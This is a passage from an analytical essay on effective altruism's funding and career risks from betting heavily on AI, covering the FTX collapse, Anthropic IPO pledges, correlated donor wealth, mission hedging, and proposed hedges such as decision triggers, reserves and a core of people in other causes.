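| 20 | 1 in 700,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

A risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, since playing one more round always has a higher expected value. But if she never stops, she is certain to lose everything eventually, so the plan of always playing another round is worth nothing.

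Cowen asked whether this would gamble humanity into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead produce "an enormously valuable existence". He had also said that the two Earths had to be far enough apart that people from one wouldn't have settled the other anyway, and had asked how anybody could know that these were the real odds. He then set these caveats aside to answer the pure hypothetical, so it isn't fair to treat the exchange as his business plan.

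The caveat about odds matters in practice because nobody can estimate the prospects of a cryptocurrency trade to within two percentage points. If the real chance of winning is 49% instead of 51%, each round loses 2% on average. The optimizer's curse also applies to a trader who makes only the bets that look best.

The usual case for altruistic risk neutrality assumes that a donor's money is small compared with what everyone else gives to the cause, but Bankman-Fried's wasn't. Suppose the good that money does grows with the square root of the total. If he has 1 unit and other donors give 1, keeping his money yields √2, or 1.41, while a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning yields an average of 0.51√3 + 0.49√1, or 1.37. He should refuse. If other donors give 100 units, the bet is very slightly better. So the larger his share of the movement's money became, the more cautious a risk-neutral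 altruist in his place should have been. He may have disagreed because he thought the good opportunities would take a long time to run out.

### How much the bet explains

Sam Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk may help to explain why he made bets that could ruin him. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at his trial that he had said he would be happy to flip a coin that might destroy the world, as long as winning would make it more than twice as good. Cowen reprinted his own exchange with Bankman-Fried in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), the month Bankman-Fried was sentenced.

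But the jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Risk neutrality is a way to weigh gambles with money a person is entitled to gamble, and it doesn't justify lying. FTX's customers hadn't agreed to any bet. They could lose their savings if Alameda's trades failed, and they had no share in the profits if the trades succeeded. A risk-neutral calculation that fully counted those losses and the damage to every charity he funded could easily have shown that the gamble wasn't worth taking. Many people have also committed financial fraud without any theory of expected value.

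The idea that good enough consequences can excuse dishonesty is more worrying. Someone who believes this can talk herself into using customers' money because she plans to give away the profits. Because of this danger, Vox called for stronger guardrails to keep the movement's principles from becoming excuses for wrongdoing. Nobody can establish how much such reasoning influenced Bankman-Fried, and his own account wouldn't be reliable evidence.

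### Cremer's criticism and the reply to it

The researcher Carla Zoe Cremer thought the movement's institutions deserved much of the blame. In May 2022, six months before the collapse, she had said on a podcast that effective altruism had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". In her Vox article *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer (2023) argued that the movement needed a humbler and more decentralised approach. A reader who summarised the article in a comment on Griffes's forum post (2023) noted that she didn't consider longtermism or utilitarianism the main cause of Bankman-Fried's conduct. She objected that people acquired and used power in the movement without scrutiny.

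Defenders of the movement can reply that one man's crime is weak evidence about which causes matter, since a pandemic is equally dangerous whoever pays for research on it. Vox was highly critical but said that effective altruism had saved lives and that this was no time to give up on it. Most members seem to have reasoned the same way, since 66% disagreed that the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's principles.

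The reply is right about causes, but Cremer's main criticism concerned how the movement handled power and risk, and the evidence supports that criticism. People could see how much depended on one person without knowing about the fraud. *How could we have avoided this?*, a forum discussion from after the collapse, lists what members already knew. About half of Alameda's staff had once left together. Bankman-Fried's fortune was a very large part of the movement's total wealth, so his downfall, from any cause, would do enormous damage. One member had pointed out the risk to the movement's reputation six months earlier. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) quotes a pseudonymous critic who warned in September 2022 that attacks on Bankman-Fried or on cryptocurrency could tarnish effective altruism.

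Even earlier, in 2017, 80,000 Hours wrote that a major scandal was perhaps the most likely way for the movement to suffer a major setback. It reasoned that one memorable story can shape how outsiders see a community of any size, much as one plane crash frightens people who have flown safely for years. It also mentioned affinity fraud, in which someone exploits the trust between members of a group. Yet it later presented Bankman-Fried as a model of earning to give. 80,000 Hours (2023) called this a mistake and acknowledged that it had linked its reputation with his.

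People knew about the risk but didn't protect themselves against it, partly because the first charity to refuse FTX's money would have lost its whole grant, while most of the benefit to the movement's reputation would have gone to others. Trust also made checking seem unnecessary. In *My updates after FTX*, Todd observed that prosecutors had charged several people who he and others had thought deeply shared their values. People who share an aim can work together with less effort because they don't need to verify everything, but this also makes them easy to deceive.

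### How far the comparison with AI goes

A shared error about AI could cause the same kind of linked losses if a few large funders changed their minds around the same time. Organisations that had hired because they expected more growth would suffer most, as they did in 2022. Careers could fail for the same reason as the charity with the $500,000 reserve, if people had given up other options because they expected AI safety jobs to keep multiplying.

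A mistaken bet on AI risk could fail much more slowly than FTX did. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, it was immediately clear that the Future Fund would stop paying. If AGI is decades away, or AI turns out to be easy to control, the evidence will probably accumulate over years. That would give some people time to leave, but others may keep their salaries and go on training new recruits long after they should have stopped.

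Honest researchers who turn out to be wrong haven't stolen anything, so nobody could sue them to recover their salaries. The damage to trust could also be smaller than after FTX, at least among people who distinguish a mistake from a crime.

AI safety has more than one donor, but 80,000 Hours, which would like funding under the banner of effective altruism to be more diverse, says that Coefficient Giving still provides most of it. The number of donors can also overstate how diversified the funding is. If one donor gives 60% of the money and four others give 10% each, the funding is about as diversified as if it came from 2.5 equal donors (1 divided by the sum of the squared shares). It is even less diversified if all five made their fortunes in the same industry.

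The biggest difference is that most members still thought the work was worthwhile after FTX collapsed. Other funders therefore had a reason to rescue some of it, and staff who lost their funding had a reason to look for new jobs in the same field. If the case for working on AI risk failed, there might still be money but no reason to spend it on that work. The recovery in members' satisfaction after 2022 is therefore weak evidence that the community would recover from that kind of error. Only a quarter of members had any concerns about the principles after FTX, and many more would have to reconsider their careers if the case for AI risk failed.

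Researchers could at least measure the effect on public opinion better, because they already have earlier survey answers. Rethink Priorities began a large repeated poll in 2024 with 4,890 American adults, and in early 2025 it asked roughly 5,600 what they knew and thought of effective altruism.

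## When the money depends on AI as well

A community can spread its people across causes, but they all still depend on AI if AI wealth pays their salaries. In the example of 1,000 people, the 600/400 split guarantees 1,200 units because the 400 people outside AI keep working when the premise fails. Suppose half their funding came from shares in AI companies. If AI stalled and those shares became worthless, the 400 might produce only 600 units.

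One person's work, savings, donations and job prospects can all depend on AI progress. Someone who works on safety at Anthropic might keep most of her savings in its shares, promise some of those shares to a malaria charity, and plan to apply to another AI company if she lost her job. If AI progress stalled, her work would matter less, her savings and her gift would shrink, and the other companies would probably stop hiring.

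### Pledged, saleable and donated money

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading the next day. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) distinguishes three promises to charity that depend on the share price.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the initial price. The company's prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled when they will give or to whom. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. TechCrunch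 estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion and that Anthropic would add $53 billion, at about $95 a share.

The founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, so anyone can recalculate the value of their pledge when the price moves. The price has moved a lot, from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to a record of $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

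| Promise | Shares (approximate) | Value at $73.85 | Value at $83 | Value at $122.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1,350 million | $100 billion | $112 billion | $165 billion |
| Employees' pledges and company match | 800 million | $59 billion | $66 billion | $98 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $63 billion | $70 billion | $103 billion |

The total rose from roughly $220 billion to more than $360 billion in eight days. The fund could also grow faster than the share price, because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value. If the starting point is $83, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition could come at $124.50.

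Donors can't yet sell most of these shares. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must schedule their sales in advance. Many can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for most of theirs. But each founder planned to sell just over 3.3 million shares in the IPO, worth about $275 million at $83 each, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*.

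Far less money has reached charities. In November Anthropic pledged $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter and two other local recipients. It had earlier committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that places people in nonprofits. Few new pledges have been made since the debut, although the US Treasury Secretary said at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. There doesn't seem to be a public total for what employees have given.

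Even after the restrictions end, the money may move slowly. Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, which let a donor claim the tax benefit now and choose charities later. The law sets no minimum annual payout for these funds, and the Public Benefit Fund has no minimum either. *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026) explains that Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund outright as a company, so Anthropic controls its decisions and can choose how much to disclose.

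### Coefficient Giving is exposed too

Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV says they moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. If the nonprofit pays for grants, a fall in the value of Anthropic's shares would still leave less to give away. Outsiders can't work out how much less without knowing the size of the stake.

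Coefficient Giving is also exposed to AI through its spending plans. When it raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion in July 2026, it said it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said this funding might grow a lot, partly because Coefficient Giving wanted to spend faster in response to the coming AI wealth. So a grant for malaria nets can depend on AI share prices even if the money for it came from somewhere else.

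Spending early makes sense if the expected money arrives. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, argued in December 2025 that if a lot of new money will reach a charity next year, a donation does more good now, before the best opportunities are gone. But if everyone reasons this way, reserves will be low when the new money is due, and charities will have trouble if it doesn't come.

Some charities outside AI are already preparing for the windfall. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, secured investments this year to build a supply chain for many more phones. Its president, Nick Allardice, said he was cautiously optimistic but didn't know exactly what would happen. The supply chain is useful even if the windfall is small. Hiring permanent staff based on a pledge would be riskier, as the Future Fund's grantees found.

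### A slowdown and a panic

If AI share prices fall because AI progress has slowed, AGI is probably further away and AI safety work is less urgent. AI safety groups would then lose money when they needed it less. Global health and animal groups would lose money too, even though malaria and factory farming would be as bad as before. These groups would also get job applications from people leaving AI safety.

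AI share prices could also fall in a financial panic while the technology kept improving. AI safety groups would then have to lay off researchers as the danger grew, and donors with no AI shares might have less to give as well. A long panic could slow AI down, because companies need investors' money to build data centres, but that would take time.

| What happens | AI share prices | Need for AI safety work | Global health and animal groups |
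|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | Fall | Falls | Lose money, get more applicants |
| Panic, but progress continues | Fall | Stays high or grows | Lose money |
| AI advances and is hard to control | Probably rise | Grows | Gain money until a catastrophe |
| AI advances and is easy to control | Rise | Falls | Gain money, get more applicants |

In the last case, the community would have been wrong about the danger, but its donors would be rich and could pay for safety researchers to retrain. So AI wealth protects the other causes against one kind of error about AI and makes another kind worse.

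November showed how loosely share prices follow AI progress. Anthropic's shares fell 36% from their first-day high of $115.10 to their low six days later. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* describes investors who feared that insiders would sell. That day, South Korea's main index fell 4.7% and Taiwan's fell by as much as 6.4%. Nobody had found that AI was slowing, and METR had recently estimated that Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

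A company's share price can also rise when it slows down. On 30 November Anthropic said it would postpone the main training of its next model until January to meet safety goals, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists other likely causes, including rumours of strong sales and the shares' entry into global stock indices, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise.

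When causes share a donor, the donor's losses can fall on them unevenly. Suppose a funder gives $600 million a year to global health, $300 million to AI safety and $100 million to animal groups. Half its wealth is in AI shares, which lose 60% of their value, so it cuts its total giving by 30%, to $700 million. If it keeps a promise to give global health $600 million, only $100 million remains for the other two, a cut of 75%. An animal charity that had never taken a position on AI could lose most of its budget.

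### Mission hedging

Paying for AI safety work with AI shares can still make sense. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Roth Tran (2017) gave the name "mission hedging" to a foundation's strategy of holding more shares than usual in companies whose activities it opposes. A foundation that fights lung cancer, for example, might buy tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares should rise and give the foundation more money to fight it. The foundation would lose money if smoking died out, but it would no longer need that money.

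Suppose a fund has $100 million and there is an even chance that AI will advance quickly or stall. It can buy bonds, which keep their value, or AI shares, which will be worth $180 million if AI advances and $20 million if it stalls. Both investments are worth $100 million on average. Each million dollars spent on AI safety does 3 units of good if AI advances and 1 if it stalls. A million dollars spent on malaria does 2 units in either case.

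| What the fund pays for | What it holds | Good done if AI advances | Good done if AI stalls | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Bonds | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| AI safety | AI shares | 540 | 20 | 280 |
| Malaria | Bonds | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Malaria | AI shares | 360 | 40 | 200 |

The AI safety fund does 40% more expected good with the shares, even though it has no more money on average. The malaria fund takes on a large risk for no gain in expected good, and it does less expected good if returns diminish. For example, if the good done grows with the square root of the money, the malaria fund does about 11% less expected good with AI shares than with bonds, while the AI safety fund does about 12% more.

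Roth Tran's formula gives the effect of moving a small part of the fund from one asset, k, to another, j, per unit of portfolio weight:

a × Cov(U, rⱼ − rₖ) + a × E[U] × E[rⱼ − rₖ]

Here a is the size of the fund, U is the good that an additional dollar does, rⱼ and rₖ are the two returns, and E means the average. The first term is positive if asset j pays more when money is more useful. The second is the ordinary difference in average returns, so even a good hedge may not be worth buying if it earns too little. For the AI safety fund, with constant returns, the second term is zero and the first is 100 × 0.8, or 80 units, which is the whole gap between 200 and 280. For malaria, U never changes, so the first term is zero as well.

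The shares fail as a hedge if a panic drives down their price while AI advances. The AI safety fund does better with bonds if the shares fall to $20 million in more than a third of the cases where AI advances. Part of that loss comes from the lower average return, and part from losing money when it is most useful. Holding shares in a single company adds another risk, because a rival could overtake Anthropic while AI as a whole advances. On 23 November, the Nasdaq index rose about 6% while Anthropic's shares fell.

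We also can't be sure that money does more good when AI advances quickly. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* reserves the word "hedging" for cases in which a dollar does more good in worse worlds. If AGI arrives within a year or two, there may be too little time to train anybody, however much a donor gives. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast is that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, perhaps before the founders can sell most of their shares. But if AI can do much of the research by then, donors could buy that labour at once.

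Mission hedging also makes it less certain how much good the community will do. In the table, the AI safety fund does either 540 or 20 units of good if it holds AI shares, and either 300 or 100 if it holds bonds. Someone who wants to be sure of having achieved something should prefer the bonds. The shares should appeal more to someone who worries about how the world turns out, because the fund then has more money when the danger is greatest.

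The strategy suits a foundation with one specific aim. Roth Tran said in the American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019) that she wasn't arguing against divestment in general, and the article notes that universities, whose aims are broad, would have no reason to hedge climate change with oil shares. Effective altruism is more like a university in this respect. Anthropic's employees also got their shares as pay, rather than choosing them as a hedge for any cause.

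### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Someone who holds stock in an AI company may be reluctant to fund work that could lower the share price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes a forum user who expects such donors to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". According to the article, groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, which want to slow or stop AI development, are unlikely to get much of this money. The head of PauseAI's American branch has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group for that reason. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so this problem affects the press as well.

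This problem is most awkward for outside reviewers. Anthropic's safety policy calls for independent reviewers with no financial interest in the company to check its claims. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the checking. A reviewer funded by those employees might be honest and still fail to convince a critic like David Sacks, who already thinks METR is too close to Anthropic.

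The reply is that people can care more about safety than about their wealth. Many of these donors say they joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and Coefficient Giving was funding AI safety before Anthropic existed. A donor who has promised to give her shares away gains less personally from a higher price, and once she has sold them she gains nothing. Buying ordinary shares from another investor gives the company no money, and Roth Tran's interviewer reports little evidence that one foundation's trades affect a company's finances.

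These points are a better reply to the charge of greed than to the charge of bias. A donor who plans to spend her Anthropic shares on malaria nets has an unselfish reason to want their price to rise, and so may find it easier to believe that Anthropic should keep going. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, makes the related complaint that utilitarians can easily persuade themselves that what suits them is good for everyone. The best evidence would be the grants that Anthropic's employees make, and the objection gets much weaker if they fund campaigns to slow their own company down.

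### More donors than in 2022, but many with the same shares

In 2022 effective altruism had two very large funders and lost one. It now has many more potential donors. Roughly half of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees take part in its donation programme, and the founders can each choose their causes. Coefficient Giving has raised more than $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing in the last few years. Longview Philanthropy and several other advisers also help rich donors choose AI safety projects. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

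No single person's crime or change of mind could stop all this money. Anthropic also has a real product, with $16.96 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, although it still made an operating loss. The FTX estate demanded donations back, but Kaufman doesn't expect anyone to reclaim Anthropic employees' past donations if the company's shares collapsed, because the employees earned their shares legitimately. Charities would lose their future income but could keep the money they had already received.

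The donors' decisions are much more independent than their wealth. If 2,650 people hold shares in one company and the correlation between their fortunes is 0.9, the effective number of independent results is about 1.1 by the earlier formula. OpenAI's foundation adds a donor with its own board, but its main asset is a 26% stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion (Olson 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*), and an AI panic would reduce the value of that too. The effective number will rise as employees sell their shares and buy other assets, or give them to charities that spend the proceeds or hold them in cash. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

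## What a community can do to limit the damage, and what it costs

Selling AI shares protects a charity's income if those shares crash, but it doesn't help a community notice that it was wrong about AI or help its members move into other work. Other hedges might, though some require much greater sacrifices than others.

| Hedge | Which error it covers | Cost if the AI premise is right | Who has proposed or tried it |
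|---|---|---|---|
| Advance trigger | AGI comes late and nobody wants to admit it | Little, unless it goes off wrongly | A reader of 80,000 Hours' announcement |
| Core of people in other causes | Any error that makes people leave AI | The AI work they would have done | Several readers of the same announcement |
| Wider range of AI work | The main danger is a different one | Fewer people on the main danger | William MacAskill |
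| Separate names and institutions | Distrust spreads from AI to other causes | Duplicated staff, perhaps weaker recruits | Some university groups |
| Reserves and more donors | A funder fails or changes its mind | Money sits idle | Charities that remember FTX |
| Second plan and savings | One person's career loses its point | Smaller donations | Individuals |

### Deciding in advance when to leave

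When 80,000 Hours announced its shift in focus to AGI in March 2025, one reader suggested that it publicly commit to covering many causes again if yearly investment in AI fell below a certain sum, or if models hadn't reached a certain benchmark by 2030. The reader left the figures for 80,000 Hours to fill in, and thought the commitment would reassure people in other causes that AI wouldn't take over the movement permanently.

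80,000 Hours promised to identify warning signs, but it doesn't seem to have published any. In October 2026 its forum announcement (80,000 Hours, 2025) still contained the promise and no list. 80,000 Hours (2026) says in its May strategy that its priorities would change if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, but it gives no date or measure. It also expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable mental work "likely by 2040", and explains in a footnote that it chose a conservative date to keep the document from becoming outdated. That is sensible for a web page, but readers must wait longer to find out whether the forecast was wrong. The announcement now uses the phrase "within the next decade", a period with no fixed end unless somebody records when it began.

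A usable trigger needs a date, a measure and a decision. For example, 80,000 Hours could promise to put a third of its research into other causes by June 2031 if, at the end of 2030, AI agents still fail most of the day-long tasks that engineers at the leading AI companies give them. Without a date, it could always wait another year. It also needs to commit to the decision in advance, or it could admit the forecast had failed and carry on as before.

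Choosing the measure is the hardest part. Suppose 80,000 Hours had promised in 2025 to change course if AI scored below 50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI has already scored far higher, so the trigger wouldn't have activated, even though AI might still be poor at ordinary jobs. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean tests and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. It describes attempts to measure the gap, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. A trigger based on work like this would be harder to score but more informative.

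A financial panic might cut spending on AI for a year while the technology kept improving, which could set off an investment trigger by mistake. An average over two or three years would be safer. Neither of the reader's measures would catch the opposite mistake, in which AI becomes very capable but is easy to control, because investment and test scores would both stay high. Detecting it would require a trigger based on how models behave when researchers test them without safeguards.

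Suppose the premise has a 50% chance of being true, and a trigger has a 60% chance of going off if the premise is false and a 10% chance if it is true. If the trigger goes off, the probability that the premise is true falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.3), or 14%. In the example of 1,000 people, a newcomer should choose AI only if that probability is above 30%, so she should choose another cause. An AI specialist who would be half as productive in another cause would contribute 1.5 units there, so she should leave AI only if the probability is below 15%, and 14% narrowly favors leaving. If panics tripled the chance of a false alarm, from 10% to 30%, the probability would fall only to 33%, and neither of them should change course.

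A trigger should therefore redirect newcomers before it moves specialists. This order suits 80,000 Hours, whose website is mainly for people at the younger end of its 18-to-45 audience.

Setting a trigger takes a few weeks of staff time and may even help people concentrate. Arden Koehler, who runs 80,000 Hours' website, thinks a central challenge for effective altruists is to stay open to changing their minds while pursuing one plan with enough focus to be effective. If they set a date for reopening the question, they wouldn't have to reopen it every month.

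### Keeping a core of people in other causes

A trigger is of little use if nobody is left to advise the people it redirects. In a comment on the announcement by 80,000 Hours (2025), an organiser of the University of Chicago's effective altruism group wrote that the group had always asked students finishing its introductory course to sign up for 80,000 Hours' advice. It would now probably stop, and didn't yet know where to send them instead. Other commenters suggested Probably Good, and one group already held its own career conversations with every student.

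80,000 Hours has kept some of its old breadth. It expected about 80% of its podcast episodes over the following two years to concern AI, up from roughly 12 of 38 in 2024, leaving about a fifth for other topics. According to its *Half-year update*, the 2026 edition of its career guide still covers fulfilling, high-impact careers in general, with two new chapters on AI. But students can't ask a book questions, and its coverage of other causes will become less accurate each year if nobody researches them.

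Expanding a small team is faster than starting from nothing. Suppose an advice service can double its staff every two years without lowering its standards. A core of five people grows to 40 in six years. A new group that spends a year finding founders and money, and then starts with two people, takes nearly ten years to reach the same size. It must also win an audience's trust during the years when people leaving AI most need its advice.

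The expected benefit of keeping a core of people in other causes could make up for the lost work on AI risk, even if nobody is risk-averse. In the earlier two-period example, people who changed fields after learning the truth were half as productive as before. Suppose instead that 50 of the 1,000 people start in other causes and, if the premise fails, train the other 950 well enough to make them 70% as productive as before.

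| Where the 1,000 people start | Premise true | Premise false | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on AI | 20,000 | 1,500 | 10,750 |
| 950 on AI, 50 in a core | 19,400 | 2,295 | 10,848 |

The core reduces the good done by 3% if the premise is true and increases it by about half if the premise is false. On average, it is worth having if it makes the people who leave AI at least 63% as productive. Fifty people may be too few to train 950, but they could at least tell them which jobs to apply for.

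What the community gives up depends on which resources are scarce. Koehler (2026) reported in *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now* that 80,000 Hours had grown to 50 staff and that staff capacity was one of its biggest bottlenecks. Assigning five of them to other causes would take a tenth of its staff away from AI. Paying another organisation to cover those causes might be cheaper. Rethink Priorities, which studies animal welfare and global health as well as AI, had a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026. That is less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving spent in 2025, and only part of Rethink Priorities' budget pays for research on AI.

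Global health needs this protection least. A commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* estimated that effective altruists spent $400 million on global health in 2021, while the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health. People who leave AI could learn global health from thousands of experts outside the movement. Farmed animal welfare has far fewer outside experts, so a core there would be harder to replace.

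The same commenter worried that global health workers would drift away from effective altruism because they have so many other places to go. Some of these workers had said at conferences that they weren't sure the movement was still for them. If they left, they would go on saving lives, but the movement would lose colleagues who could help its AI specialists change fields.

### Spreading out within AI

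In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill proposes widening the movement's work on AI beyond safety, to questions such as what character AI systems should have, whether they deserve rights and who should govern space. He thinks one more person in these neglected fields usually does more good than one more technical safety researcher, so on his view the community can hedge this way without doing less good. He accepts that the argument will look weak to someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, since each person who moves leaves one fewer working to prevent it.

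The wider agenda makes the community less dependent on a single danger, but every item still depends on AGI. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving while the work matters, and if it does, each danger independently has a 50% chance of being serious. A community that works on one danger then has a 75% chance of achieving nothing. Working on two lowers that to 62.5%, and working on four lowers it to 53%. Adding more AI problems can't lower it below 50%, which is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive while the work matters.

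The new fields do help with smaller errors about timing. MacAskill estimates that a typical student in a university group is 20 and needs about three years before she can contribute much to AI safety, so a student who joined in 2025 would start contributing in 2028 at the earliest. That could be too late to help keep AI under control, but questions about rights and political power would still be open. He concedes that the new fields do less good if AGI arrives within about three years, and they would lose much of their urgency if it took forty.

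MacAskill doesn't want everyone to bet on AI, and says the ideal movement would cope if better-than-human AI took much longer than ten years. He compares effective altruism to Y Combinator, an investor that backs start-ups in any industry but has lately given about 90% of its places to AI companies. Being open to any industry is only a partial hedge, though. Y Combinator can back different companies next year, but a crash in AI would still hit nearly everything it backed this year.

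### Separate names and institutions

*Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* proposes that the two fields grow apart. AI safety would recruit mainly from AI researchers, and effective altruism would grow in other causes and as a movement in its own right. The author was very uncertain about this proposal. If the fields were more separate and the AI forecasts failed, people might be less likely to blame a malaria charity.

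A new name alone probably wouldn't achieve much, because journalists can trace donors and friendships, as they did with Dario Amodei. Separate boards, funders and conferences would be more convincing, but they cost more. Separation could also help AI safety. At a London conference in 2023, one commenter met a woman who hadn't known that effective altruism events covered AI safety until someone suggested she attend, after she had done a fellowship in the field.

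Koehler wants to keep the link. She argues that nobody yet has a reliable recipe for making AGI go well, so the field needs people who keep questioning their plans. The field also offers money, status and power, and people resist those more easily in a community that rewards them for doing what is right. She doubts that anyone could build a better movement in time.

Koehler also sees value in a community whose members would leave AI if something else became more pressing. This may be the best reason to keep the link, since someone who sees herself only as an AI safety researcher has less reason to ask whether she should be one. One critic replied that effective altruists who train in AI safety tend to end up at AI companies and support Anthropic whatever happens. If that is right, the link isn't making people much more independent.

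A compromise would separate the institutions and let people move between them. MacAskill suggests that universities have both kinds of group where possible, with many shared events. The main drawback is that organisers are scarce, and an AI safety group can currently attract students very easily.

80,000 Hours has chosen to keep its name for both. When a reader asked whether a separate brand would protect its credibility if AI progress stalled, Koehler accepted that its reputation might suffer, but said she would still feel good about having told people what the organization believed.

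### Reserves and second plans

A charity should hold enough in reserve to keep running until it can replace its largest donor or shrink in an orderly way. Suppose it gets $1 million a year from a donor with AI shares and would need a year to replace her. If money does 5% more good now than next year, holding a $1 million reserve costs the equivalent of $50,000 a year. With a 10% yearly chance of losing the donor, the reserve is worth holding if it would prevent more than $500,000 of damage from sudden closures and redundancies when she leaves. New donors help most if they would keep giving even after changing their minds about AI, so a charity should ask why they give as well as how they made their money.

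An individual can set a trigger for reconsidering her career, with a date and the name of someone outside AI who will ask her about it. If she saves 15% of her take-home pay, she will have a year's living costs in a little under six years, or in less than two and a half if she saves 30%. She might donate less while she saves. Skills that other causes need are also worth learning if they make her better at her present job.

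### Who should pay for the hedge

Nobody has much reason to join the core alone. In the example, one person who leaves AI gives up 2 expected units in the first period and can't retrain 950 people by herself. She would rather stay in AI and let 50 others form the core, but if everybody thinks this way, no core will form.

Organisations face the same temptation. In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours said there was room for others to start new projects in the causes it was leaving. The Centre for Effective Altruism replied that it saw opportunities to fill some of the gaps. Each organisation can reasonably specialise, but somebody has to check that others fill the gaps it leaves.

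Two commenters disagreed about whether 80,000 Hours should be the adviser that covers all causes. One argued that the movement needs such an adviser and that 80,000 Hours already had the experience and reputation. The other replied that the movement also needs a strong adviser on AI right now, and that perhaps only 80,000 Hours could become one quickly enough. On the second view, 80,000 Hours should specialise in AI if others could learn to give general advice sooner than AI advice. That seems plausible, since Probably Good already gives general advice, but it needs enough money to serve the students whom 80,000 Hours used to advise.

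Donors who got rich from AI are well placed to pay for the core. Five years of a budget the size of Rethink Priorities' would cost $37.5 million, about 14% of what each Anthropic founder planned to raise by selling shares in the company's flotation. The donors should pay in advance and in cash, because a yearly grant could disappear in the same crash that made the core necessary. People who already work on malaria or farmed animals shouldn't have to pay for it, since they didn't make the bet.
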